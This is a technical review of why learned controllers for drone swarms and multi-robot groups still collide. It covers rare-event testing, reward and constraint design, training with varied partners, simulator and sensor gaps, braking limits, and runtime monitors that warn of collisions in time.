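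Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but they may still not be independent, because many of them share the same trained policy. Each of Geles and colleagues' results by group size is based on 256 races, flown by only four trained policies. More races would measure those four policies more precisely, but would provide little information about a fifth policy from a new training run, which might be better or worse than all of them. Similarly, a bound obtained on one track applies only to further flights on that track, with the same drones and the same start.

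### Making rare failures common

Even simulation takes a lot of computation when failures are rare enough. Aircraft designers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If one encounter in a billion ends that way, a tester has to simulate billions of encounters to get a reliable estimate, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The alternative is to deliberately make dangerous situations more frequent.

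Importance sampling does this and then corrects for it. The tester draws situations $x$ from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the real one $f$, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_k)}{q(x_k)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run }k\text{ fails}]$$

Suppose a strong gust strikes one flight in 1,000, and two drones collide in 20% of flights with a gust and never in calm air. The true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one flight in 5,000. A tester who simulates gusts in half of the flights will see about 100 collisions in 1,000 runs. Gusts are 500 times as common in the test as in reality, so each collision gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, with a typical error of about 9%. Ordinary simulation would need around 555,000 runs for the same precision.

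The method works well here because the tester knew where the danger was. If a second cause that the tester hasn't thought of leads to collisions in three of every 10,000 calm flights, the true rate becomes 0.0005. The test contains only 500 calm flights, so it has an 86% chance of missing the second cause entirely, and the estimate will then be about 0.0002, less than half the true rate. If one calm flight ends in a collision, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to 0.0022, more than four times the true rate. The method is still right on average over many repetitions, but a single test will probably be badly wrong.

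This happens with real estimators. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, found that existing methods can break down when failures lie in several separate regions, and they designed one that searches the regions in parallel. The popular cross-entropy method adapts the test distribution step by step towards failures it has already found, so it can miss others. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the cross-entropy method's samples with the failures from ordinary simulation in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the method missed two groups of failures that were prominent in the true distribution.

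The estimate also depends on where $f$ comes from. If gusts are ten times as common in a real warehouse as in the model, the collisions they cause will be ten times as common too, and taking more samples from the model won't reveal the error. Aviation has an advantage because its models of how aircraft meet are based on nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States, but designers of new types of aircraft may have to rely on expert judgement. Real flights serve mainly to check the simulator. During the development of ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters to correct its models and find faults, not to establish a collision rate.

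### Searching for the worst case

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to search for likely near mid-air collisions in a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust or a sensor error. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the controller respond, and returns how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The program receives a high reward for reaching a failure through probable disturbances, so it learns to find likely failures. The method doesn't need access to the controller's internal workings, which makes it suitable for neural networks.

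The result is a path to failure and the probability of that path. This helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it is not a failure rate. For example, if the most likely path had a probability of one in a million and 10,000 other paths were each half as likely, the system would fail in about 0.5% of runs.

Adversarial search looks for situations in which the controller does badly, regardless of how likely they are. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses disagreement between agents to choose which starting positions to test. Cooperating agents trained on a shared reward should expect similar returns, so if one expects 100 from a starting position and its partner expects 20, they have probably not learned to coordinate there. The tester simulates only the positions with a large disagreement and skips those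 that look harmless. In most of the tested configurations, across four benchmark environments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone.

But the method requires each agent to have its own estimate of the value of its actions. Policies trained with PPO, like those in both drone studies, don't supply one. The method also checks only the starting position, so it misses agents that agree at first but disagree later.

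*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes programs that search for missions in which false position signals can lead to a collision in the swarm. One program found such a weakness in 48.8% of cases on average. Another succeeded in 60.2% of cases with one popular swarm control algorithm and 86.5% with a second. Both found weaknesses more often in larger swarms, which agrees with the results for ordinary collisions. These percentages measure how often the searches succeeded under interference chosen to cause a crash, not how often a swarm will crash in normal use.

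A low failure count may reflect a good controller or a poor search, because the number of failures found depends heavily on the search method. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a single testing agent found 12 failures per 100 highway scenarios. Several agents working separately found 14, and several sharing their findings found 52. At a roundabout, sharing gave slightly worse results, with 52 failures found compared with 58 without it.

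A search that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret, even if it includes the hardest tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points to evidence that an agent may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. The paper therefore recommends spreading tests evenly, with each new test far from those the agent has already passed. This improves the chance of finding an unknown weakness but can't prove that none is left.

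Developers can use the failures they find to repair a controller. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) sampled varied failures for several robotics problems, including robot swarms and drones in formation, and then adjusted the controllers to remove them. In hardware experiments, the repaired controllers were five times as robust. However, passing the cases used for repair shows only that the repair worked on those cases. To measure the new failure rate, the team has to run new tests drawn from the conditions in which the robots will operate.

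## Why do collisions remain after training?

Longer training reduces only some kinds of collision. Even a fully trained policy will collide if its reward function favours risking one. Other collisions happen because neighbours behave differently from those in training, because the simulator or sensors leave something out, or because the danger appears too late for any command to help.

### The reward makes some risks worth taking

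Suppose a collision costs a drone 100 points, and slowing down to let a neighbour pass costs 0.05. If flying on raises the probability of a collision by $\Delta p$, it costs the drone $100\,\Delta p$ on average. Flying on is the better choice whenever

$$100\,\Delta p<0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\Delta p<0.0005$$

A policy that maximises this reward accepts an extra collision risk of up to one in 2,000 each time. If it makes 20 such choices in a run, each with a risk just below that limit, it will collide in about 1% of runs. A perfect optimiser would do the same, so these collisions don't mean that the learning failed.

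Discounting raises the limit on acceptable risk, because slowing down reduces the reward now and a collision reduces it later. With the discount factor that Geles and colleagues use for their racing drones, the limit rises to about 0.0011 for a collision one second away. For a collision three seconds away, it is almost 0.005, nearly ten times the limit without discounting.

The real reward in the racing study leads to much larger risks. A drone earns one point for each metre of progress towards the next gate. The penalty for hitting a rival is one point plus a small amount that grows with speed. At 22 metres per second, the total penalty is about 1.2 points, which the drone earns back in about 1.2 metres of progress.

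A crash loses the drone about 21 points, mostly because it ends the flight and the drone gets no further reward. At an average of 15 metres per second, the drone gets 0.3 points per control step, so with discounting, all its future progress is worth about 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20 points. A manoeuvre that saves a tenth of a second gains 1.5 metres, or 1.5 points, so it increases the expected reward unless it raises the risk of a crash by more than about seven percentage points. This estimate leaves out the terms for rank, rotation and closeness to rivals, which are too small to change the result much.

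The penalty for flying close to a rival stays small until just before contact. At each step, a drone flying at 22 metres per second, 15 centimetres from a rival, loses about 0.04 points for closeness and can earn up to 0.44 for progress.

Geles and colleagues tested different values of the coefficient that makes both penalties grow with speed. For each value, they raced four league-play policies against copies of themselves, four drones at a time. Lower values gave faster, riskier flight, and higher values gave safer, slower flight. They chose 0.01, which kept lap times competitive and gave a race completion of just over 89%. Safer settings were available, so the designers accepted some of the missing 11% in exchange for speed. They didn't vary the fixed part of each penalty, so the test doesn't show what a much heavier penalty for every collision would do.

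Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dashing for the Golden Snitch*, made a similar trade more openly. Their stated goal is the shortest average flight time, on condition that no two drones ever come closer than a set distance. In training they replace that condition with penalties, which they call a "soft collision-free mechanism". A drone gains 5 points for reaching a waypoint and loses 0.5 for each hundredth of a second it spends within collision range of another drone (the range includes a safety margin). It loses more for approaching another drone at speed. But drones that fly side by side without getting closer lose only the 0.5, so reaching one waypoint offsets a tenth of a second within that range.

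In thousands of simulated runs on five tracks, the collision rate, measured as average collisions per drone per run, was between 0 and 1.4% for two drones trained this way and between 7.2% and 24.5% for three. Larger groups were also slower on the figure-of-eight track, where the average lap took 2.65 seconds for one drone, 3.38 for two and 3.99 for three. Collisions increased even though laps were slower, so the trade-off between speed and safety can't be the only cause.

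A heavier penalty can make the robots safer but stop them from doing their task. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation where three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. With a light penalty, the policy left one robot behind because that reduced the expected penalty. When the penalty was 25 times as heavy, the robots stayed safe but ignored the goals.

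Chiu and colleagues saw something similar when they made simulated collisions more violent during training. On their straight course, drones collided with each other less often, but whole-group success fell from 88% to 2%, mostly because drones no longer reached their goals.

### A limit on average cost still allows collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward. The designer defines a separate safety cost $c_t$, for instance 1 for each collision, and sets a limit $d$ on it:

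$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. The designer no longer has to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. But the limit applies to an average over runs, so a controller can meet it and still collide occasionally. If a collision counts as 1 and ends the run, a limit of 0.01 without discounting permits a collision in one run out of 100. With a discount factor of 0.985 and 50 steps per second, a collision three seconds into the run counts as only 0.10. The same limit then permits collisions in nearly 10% of runs, as long as none happens earlier than that.

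An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed across runs. If the cost is the number of time steps spent in contact, 100 runs with one step of contact each have the same average cost as 99 runs with no contact and one run with 100 steps of it.

A limit of zero would rule out collisions in principle, but it works badly with the most popular training method, the Lagrangian method. This method multiplies the safety cost by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the task cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers $\lambda$ while the policy is below it. A cost that is never negative can't fall below a limit of zero, so $\lambda$ can rise but never come down. A large $\lambda$ then causes large updates to the network whenever a violation occurs, which destabilises training.

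Zhang and colleagues point out that the official code of one such multi-agent method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, changes $\lambda$ so slowly that it depends largely on its starting value throughout training. In practice, the method therefore acts like a fixed penalty and has the same problems. When they let $\lambda$ change faster, training became less stable, and the method performed worst of all the methods compared in one set of simulated tasks.

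Their own method, Def-MARL, aims at zero violations by a different route. It gives the policy a budget $z$ for the cost of the task and trains it to minimise

$$\max\Big\{\max_{k}\,h(x^k),\ J(\pi)-z\Big\}$$

Here $h(x^k)$ is positive if any robot is unsafe at step $k$, so the first term is the worst violation in the whole run. $J(\pi)$ is the total cost of the task, and the second term is the amount by which it exceeds the budget. Training reduces the larger of the two terms rather than their sum, so good progress on the task cannot offset a collision. A violation late in the run counts as much as an early one, and safe steps elsewhere do not reduce it.

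The policy trains with many different budgets. During operation, each robot picks the smallest budget for which a second network predicts that it will stay safe. Because a larger budget allows less efficient flight, the robot can fly more cautiously when the network predicts more danger.

In six simulated tasks with three robots each, between 97.9% and 99.0% of robots stayed safe for the whole run. The other 1% to 2% became unsafe even though the mathematical problem allows no violations. One reason is that the network that predicts violations makes mistakes.

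Zhang and colleagues can compensate for these mistakes by requiring the prediction to be safe by a margin. In a task where the robots form a line, 93.4% of robots stayed safe without a margin, 98.6% with the margin used in the main experiments, and 100% with the largest margin. Task performance was about 25% worse with the largest margin than with none. The 100% result comes from three trained policies, each tested from 32 starting positions. Even if all 96 runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% of runs.

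The method works well in large groups if the robots have enough space. A policy trained with eight robots kept 99.5% of 512 robots safe at the same density, so two or three robots still became unsafe in an average run. In real flights, three small drones passed through a narrow corridor from 16 starting positions without a failure, a result consistent with a failure rate as high as 17%.

Much of the same team found that averages can also hide safety violations when training with control barrier functions. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy alongside a learned barrier function. For each state and command, the barrier function gives a number $C$, which is zero or negative if the command meets the safety condition. Suppose training required only that the average of $C$ be at most zero. A policy with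 $C$ at −1 in 99 states and +50 in one would have an average of −0.49, so it would pass despite a serious violation.

The method therefore trains on $\max\{0,C\}$. Safe states count as zero and can't offset the dangerous one, so the average in the example becomes 0.5 and the policy fails. The resulting policies had safety rates close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues say that safety is guaranteed when the condition holds in every state, but that learning rarely achieves this. Training visits a limited number of states and doesn't guarantee that the network will behave well in the others.

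### Policies learn to fly with particular partners

Training can prepare a policy only for the kinds of neighbours it meets in the simulator. Geles and colleagues compared four ways of choosing those neighbours. The table shows results from their 64,000 simulated races with mixed line-ups and from a separate test in which each policy raced copies of itself.

| Training method | Rivals in training | Average lap, mixed races | Result in mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
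|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent | Three policies that train at the same time | 5.02 s | Safer than single-agent, but unreliable against unfamiliar rivals | About 60% completion |
| Self-play | Its own earlier versions | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League play | Its own earlier versions and 20 fixed policies | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

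Single-agent policies crash because they can't see their rivals. All the copies choose the same fast line to the first gate and meet there.

The independent policies do receive their rivals' positions and velocities. Four networks train together in the same races and learn to avoid one another almost perfectly by each flying a different line through the course. When four copies of one network race each other, all four steer toward the same line, and on average they complete only about 60% of the race. The networks had learned where three particular rivals would be, so they were much worse at avoiding different ones.

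These policies would have seemed almost perfectly safe if developers had tested them only with their training partners. The self-driving policies of Sisask and colleagues have the same weakness, because their convention about who gives way works only among vehicles that share it.

League play makes it harder for the learner to rely on one set of partners. Training saves about 55 earlier versions of the learner, and by the end the newest is about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The old versions stay in the pool so that the learner doesn't lose its ability to deal with clumsy flying. Of the 20 fixed policies, four are single-agent policies that fly fast and ignore other robots, and 16 are snapshots of independently trained policies that fly unusual lines.

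In groups of one to eight copies, an average of 23.30% of league-play drones crashed, compared with 77.99% of single-agent drones. The league-play rate is about 70% lower, although Geles and colleagues describe the reduction as "over 50%". They may mean the difference in percentage points, which is about 55.

League play also produced faster laps than self-play in the mixed races (4.96 seconds against 5.06) and a higher completion rate, so the extra safety didn't come from flying more slowly. Some of the collisions under self-play were failures to learn, and training with better partners removed them.

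The mixed races probably overstate the advantage of league play, however. Eight of the 20 policies in the test pool were single-agent or independently trained, the same two types that make up the league's fixed pool. League-play drones had therefore practised against those styles, unlike self-play drones. The comparison shows that practice against a style of flying helps against rivals who use it, but it is weaker evidence about completely new kinds of rivals. The real races against a human pilot are a better test of this, but there were only nine.

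### The simulator and the sensors leave things out

A policy can learn to handle a physical effect only if the simulator includes it. For drones that fly close together, the most important such effect is downwash, the stream of air that the rotors push downwards. The racing simulator calculates the initial speed of this air as

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}}$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of the air and $A$ the area swept by the propellers. For a hovering racing drone this gives about 7 metres per second, and at full thrust about 18. In each simulation step, the program releases 96 particles beneath each rotor. They spread out and slow down, and other drones that fly through them experience a local wind.

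Geles and colleagues tested the effect of this model with two drones flying in circles with a three-metre radius, the upper drone 0.5 metres above the lower. The upper drone couldn't see the lower one and flew steadily. The lower drone started 0.1 or 0.5 seconds behind so that it had to cope with the airflow from above. The team made 15 flights in each configuration.

When Geles and colleagues trained the policy without downwash, the lower drone's altitude varied considerably whenever it followed the upper one. When they included downwash in training, the lower drone kept its altitude and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air, even when it had started half a second behind. The policy had learned a sensible response to an effect it would otherwise have first encountered in flight. But the experiment measured altitude and the angle between the drones, not collisions, so we don't know how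 many collisions training with downwash prevents. Geles and colleagues call their airflow model "only a very coarse approximation", so the policy may have learned to handle a wake somewhat different from the real one.

Randomising the simulator protects against errors that the designer has thought of. The racing study varies thrust by 10% either way, so a policy can handle a motor that is 5% weak. It was not trained on a chipped propeller that loses 20% of its thrust, or on a fault that the simulator has no parameter for. Geles and colleagues also add noise to the measurements and sometimes hide rivals from the network during training, which helps with brief gaps in the data but not with a rival that stays hidden.

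A simulation that closely matches reality for one drone may not do so for a group. When Wang and colleagues flew a single real drone around their star-shaped track, it differed from the simulation by just 0.011 seconds. But a lone drone never flies through another drone's downwash or depends on another's position data.

Some information never reaches the network. The small drones of Chiu and colleagues detect obstacles up to two metres away with four distance sensors that have gaps between them. The network has no memory, so it has no information about an obstacle once that obstacle passes into a gap. The simulated sensors used in training don't detect other drones, so to match them, the real drones treat a sensor's view as clear when another drone is in it. A drone therefore relies entirely on radio for its neighbours' positions, and the adjustment may also hide an obstacle behind a neighbour.

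That dependence makes the radio rate important. Cutting it from 50 messages a second to five did no visible harm at half a metre per second. The rates in between show no trend. On the swap course, whole-group success ranged from 41% at 45 messages a second to 53% at 25, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with about 50 runs per rate. The test therefore rules out a large effect at this speed, but it could easily have missed a small one.

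At higher speeds, old messages become dangerous because a drone can change course between them. Each message contains the sender's velocity, so a receiver can estimate the sender's current position. If the sender accelerates at $a$ for $t$ seconds after the message, that estimate can be wrong by $\tfrac12 a t^2$. At five messages a second, the error can reach 2 centimetres for a drone accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, and almost 1.4 metres for a racing drone accelerating at 7 g. Training can't recover information that hasn't arrived, but a policy can learn to keep a greater distance when its information may be old.

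### Some states are already lost

Two drones approaching head-on need enough space to stop. They can avoid a collision by braking if

$$d-D_s\ \ge\ v\,\tau+\frac{v^2}{2\,(a_i+a_j)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between them, $D_s$ is the smallest permitted separation, $v$ is their closing speed, and $\tau$ is the delay before they start to brake. Their maximum decelerations are $a_i$ and $a_j$, and $a_j$ is zero for a fixed obstacle. Chiu and colleagues use this condition, without the delay, in the filter that shapes their training reward.

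Suppose two drones close at 4 metres per second, each can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and braking starts after a delay of a tenth of a second. They need 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 metres to avoid a collision if both brake, and 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 metres if only one does. If the gap is 1.5 metres when they first detect each other, both must brake to avoid a collision, and if it is only 1 metre, braking is too late even if both do it.

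Late detection is much worse for fast robots because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A drone that has a two-metre sensor range, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and waits up to 67 milliseconds for its next sensor image can stop for an obstacle straight ahead at speeds up to about 4 metres per second. The drones in the LEARN study flew at 2 metres per second at most, so they had enough room to stop for an obstacle in plain view. Obstacles that come into view late, from behind another obstacle or out of a blind spot, are harder to avoid. With only 30 centimetres of free space, the same drone can stop only if it is flying below 1.5 metres per second.

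A drone that fails the braking condition may still avoid a collision by swerving, which takes much less space at racing speeds. A drone closing at 30 metres per second that can accelerate at 60 metres per second squared in any direction needs 7.5 metres to stop, but it can move 20 centimetres sideways in 0.08 seconds, or about 2.5 metres of approach. In a head-on test by Wang and colleagues, two real drones swerved past each other at a distance of 35 centimetres without braking abruptly.

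Swerving needs free space at the side, which a gate frame or a third drone may block. If a drone has one neighbour in front and another close behind, braking may cause one collision and flying on may cause the other. A collision is unavoidable only when every available command leads to one. Chiu and colleagues penalise a policy in training whenever it reaches a state in which no combination of thrusts meets all the safety conditions at once. The policy can then learn to slow down or keep to one side a second or two before it would reach such a state, provided its observations contain some sign of the danger.

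Other vehicles sometimes cause collisions that a learned controller cannot avoid. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that more than half of their policy's collisions in the Waymax test were unavoidable because of what other cars did. But they were judging their own system, and a more cautious driver might have kept enough distance to avoid some of those collisions.

### What more training can change

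More training helps when the policy could have avoided the collision but hasn't learned how. It can reduce overfitting to partners, as the results of league play show, and can teach the policy to handle physical effects that a better simulator can supply. But the additional training has to include something new, such as different partners or more accurate physics. Months more of independent training would only make the four networks better at avoiding each other.

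The program also sees too few examples of rare failures to learn much from them. If every practice flight in the racing study lasted its full 30 seconds, the 200 million control steps would make about 133,000 flights, and a failure that occurs in one flight out of 10,000 would appear about 13 times. The program adjusts the network 5,500 times, each time on a fresh batch of experience, so almost all the batches would contain no example of that failure. Doubling the training time would take another 27 hours and add only about 13 more examples, whereas deliberately starting flights from dangerous situations could supply thousands.

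A larger network doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Chiu and colleagues doubled the width of their network, whole-group success fell from 88% to 75.5% on the straight course and from 48% to 34% on the swap course. They conclude that how a policy is trained matters more than its size.

Training longer with the same reward won't remove collisions that result from risks the reward favors, and may even make the policy better at taking the amount of risk that maximizes reward. To remove these collisions, the designer has to change the objective and accept slower flight. Collisions caused by missing information call for better sensors, faster radio or more distance between the robots. No controller can prevent a collision once there is too little room to brake or swerve, so any intervention has to come before that point.

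## How can a monitor tell in time that a collision is coming?

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. *PREFAIL* (2026), which predicts failures in robots that lift and place objects, counts a correct prediction as an error if it comes too late for the robot to intervene.

### The time budget

Before two drones can stop, they have to measure their positions, exchange them, compute the collision risk, change their thrust and brake. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) measured how long most of these steps took on eight drones flying outdoors. The drones used GPS, a small onboard computer and low-power radios, and flew at up to 10 metres per second.

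Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, each at 10 metres per second, so the gap closes at 20 metres per second. The table uses the delays from that study and assumes that a drone takes 0.15 seconds to begin braking and then slows at 5 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest GPS position | up to 0.125 s | 2.5 m |
| Wait for the next safety check | up to 0.5 s | 10 m |
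| Computation | 0.005 s | 0.1 m |
| Radio broadcast | about 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Start of braking | 0.15 s | 3 m |
| Braking to a stop | 2 s | 20 m |
| Position errors and size of the drones | | 3.5 m |
| Total | 3.3 s | 49.1 m |

At their initial speed, the drones would cover 49.1 metres in 2.5 seconds, so the monitor has to look at least that far ahead. The alarm must come while they are still 26.5 metres apart, or 1.3 seconds before impact.

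Computation takes almost none of this time, and the radio is the bottleneck. Only about 60% of messages arrived, and each lost message adds another half second, or 10 metres. Phillips and colleagues look four seconds ahead, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare in this example, enough for three lost messages. If losses are independent, four messages in a row are lost 2.6% of the time. A drone that stops can still be hit by a neighbour that keeps moving, so both drones need to receive a message in time, and the chance of that is about 95%. The slowest message in the tests took 2.8 seconds, which is longer than the spare time.

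Phillips and colleagues also derive a rule for how often to broadcast. They want a 99% chance that at least one of five messages arrives before the collision, and they set the interval to $(\tau_b+T)/4$, where $T$ is how far ahead the monitor looks and $\tau_b$ is how long a broadcast takes. The plus sign should be a minus, because a slower broadcast leaves less time before the collision. The correct interval is $(T-\tau_b)/4$, or 0.875 seconds instead of 1.125. Even with this correction, the fifth message can arrive at the moment of impact, too late to brake. The team flew with a half-second interval, which is safer than either.

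A radio that takes half a second to broadcast would be too slow for racing drones. Two drones flying head-on at 22 metres per second each would close 22 metres in that time.

### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Alarm rule | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and time thresholds | Relative position and velocity | The robots will soon pass too close | Correct if both keep their velocity | Sudden turns |
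| Reachable sets | Position, velocity, error limits, motion model | Two robots' sets overlap | No collision within the time considered, if the model and limits hold | Large sets cause false alarms |
| Learned danger scores | Observations, or the policy's own outputs | The score passes a threshold | None by itself | Unfamiliar situations |
| Conformal margins | Predicted positions and past prediction errors | Predicted separation is below the minimum plus a margin | A chosen average coverage, if new runs resemble old ones | Robots that react to one another |

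### Distance and time thresholds

For two robots with relative position $\Delta x$ and relative velocity $\Delta v$, the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that moment are

$$t^*=-\frac{\Delta x\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|^2},\qquad d^*=\|\Delta x+\Delta v\,t^*\|$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted distance at closest approach, $d^*$, is below the minimum separation and the time until closest approach, $t^*$, is positive but shorter than the time budget. For example, a neighbour 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, closing at 4 metres per second, will be closest in 2.5 seconds and pass 1 metre away. *Integrated Sensing, Communication and Control enabled Agile UAV Swarm* (2026) sets the minimum separation from the size of the two bodies, the response time of the brakes and the error in the predicted path.

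The formula assumes that no robot turns, so it predicts no collision for two drones flying side by side, 1 metre apart at the same velocity. But if one swerves towards the other at 5 metres per second squared, they touch in under 0.6 seconds. An alarm based on a minimum distance would cover this case, but Phillips and colleagues note that the large separations used in aviation would set off constant false alarms in a swarm that flies close together on purpose.

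### Reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state a robot can reach within a given time. If two robots' sets don't overlap, the robots can't collide in that time, provided the motion model and the limits on measurement error are right.

Every half second, each drone in Phillips and colleagues' system computes a box around its possible positions and velocities. The program starts with a box around the measured state that allows for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second, then moves the faces outwards as far as the drone's motion could carry them in four seconds. Smaller time steps give a tighter box, so the program keeps halving the step until it has used its 5 milliseconds of computing time. A tighter box can prevent false alarms. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50.

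The drone then broadcasts its box, and every drone that receives it checks for an overlap with its own. In the test, the swarm tracked a target on the ground, and then all the drones received orders to fly to the same point. A drone that detected an overlap braked and hovered. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones avoided every one.

If those 140 detections were independent, the true miss rate would be below 2.1% with 95% confidence. They probably weren't, because several drones flew towards the same point at once. Phillips and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that raised an alarm constantly would also detect every collision.

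The drones followed a scripted mission, and the motion of drones under a learned controller would be harder to bound. Each box is predicted from a drone's current motion and doesn't cover everything the drone could do next. A drone that accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared for four seconds would be 40 metres from its predicted path. A box that allowed for this in both directions would be at least 80 metres wide, and the mission area was only about 88 metres square, so the eight boxes would overlap almost constantly. A monitor for a learned controller therefore has to predict less far ahead, or assume that the controller won't use the drone's full agility.

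Because one box covers the whole four seconds, two drones that cross the same point three seconds apart can also trigger a false alarm.

### Learned danger scores

*CollisionGAT* (Debbas, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) trained a network to check each step a group of simulated robots proposes. The network receives the robots' current and proposed positions, along with nearby obstacles, and gives each robot a risk score. Exact geometric calculations supplied the correct answers for training.

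In a test of 9,950 decisions in continuous motion, the network detected 99.96% of the unsafe steps, and about 9% of its warnings were false. The warning comes one step ahead, which is enough for these simulated robots because they can stay where they are. But a real drone moving at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, even at the braking rate assumed above.

Debbas and colleagues then connected the network to a controller that slows or holds a robot after a warning. In 100 simulated worlds with 7 to 13 robots each, there were no collisions, but in 34 worlds the group stalled before every robot had arrived. The controller followed planned waypoints, so the experiment doesn't show how well the network would monitor a learned policy.

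Other scores estimate danger further ahead. A safety value network learns from simulated runs whether a state tends to lead to a collision later. Chiu and colleagues describe systems that keep the original policy in control while such a network rates the state as safe, and switch to a backup otherwise. The network can rate a dangerous state as safe if its training data included nothing similar.

Ensemble disagreement is meant to catch such cases. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting values. Their outputs are usually similar on familiar inputs and often differ on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread triggers an alarm. But the networks can all be wrong in the same way, especially if they were trained in the same faulty simulator.

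A monitor can also learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when the current run differs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) did this for single robots trained by imitation, with about 74% accuracy on real hardware. The method needs no recorded failures, which is useful when failures are rare. However, it can raise false alarms when an input is unfamiliar but safe, and it can miss a coming collision between two drones in a familiar situation.

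*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do. This rule gave far fewer false alarms than raising an alarm on either sign alone, and it still predicted 91% of failures. The paper recommends accepting either sign where a failure could hurt people, because this detects failures sooner.

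A policy's own outputs can predict danger poorly. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measured how well various signals separate safe from dangerous decisions by simulated robots that follow written directions. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous decision gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Signals from the policies scored between 0.301 and 0.673. A simple measure of the free space ahead, taken from depth images, scored between 0.759 and 0.832 on one benchmark. The robot's recent movement scored even higher, but mostly because robots kept pushing against the same obstacle, and this signal can't warn of the first contact.

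### The racing drones' value maps

The racing drones of Geles and colleagues already have a network that resembles a danger score, the critic used in training, because a crash sharply lowers the return it estimates. To see what the critic had learned, the team took four moments from a real overtaking manoeuvre. For each moment, they computed and mapped the critic's estimate for different drone positions in a vertical plane, with everything else fixed.

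The maps show low values around the opponents and along the paths they are about to fly, so the critic responds to where an opponent is going as well as to where it is. Geles and colleagues present the maps as a way to inspect what the network has learned about risk. They did not test the critic as a monitor, so there is no alarm threshold, detection rate, false-alarm rate or warning time.

Such a test might well give poor results, because a low value can have harmless causes. A drone loses about 21 points for a crash and gains one for each metre of progress, so a 10% risk of an immediate crash lowers the value about as much as losing two metres of progress. To correct the maps for this, the team assumed that a drone at any position beyond the next gate had already passed it, since the values there would otherwise have been artificially low. A network trained to predict only collisions would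 avoid this confusion. The critic also learned from the same simulated races as the policy, so both are likely to be wrong about the same unfamiliar rivals.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply it to robots that predict one another's paths. The designer records the largest prediction error in each of $K$ past runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest, $U_{(1)}\le\dots\le U_{(K)}$. If the error may exceed the margin in a share $\varepsilon$ of new runs, the margin is

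$$\hat q=U_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (K+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a monitor predicts a neighbouring drone's position one second ahead, and its largest error in each of nine runs was 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15, 19 and 30 centimetres. For 80% coverage, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 19 centimetres, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the drones must stay 50 centimetres apart, the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted separation falls below 69 centimetres.

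The count is $K+1$ because the new run joins the nine old ones to make ten. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the errors are ranked by size. It is at most 19 centimetres exactly when it is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 80%. The argument holds even if the predictor is bad, though the margin is then larger.

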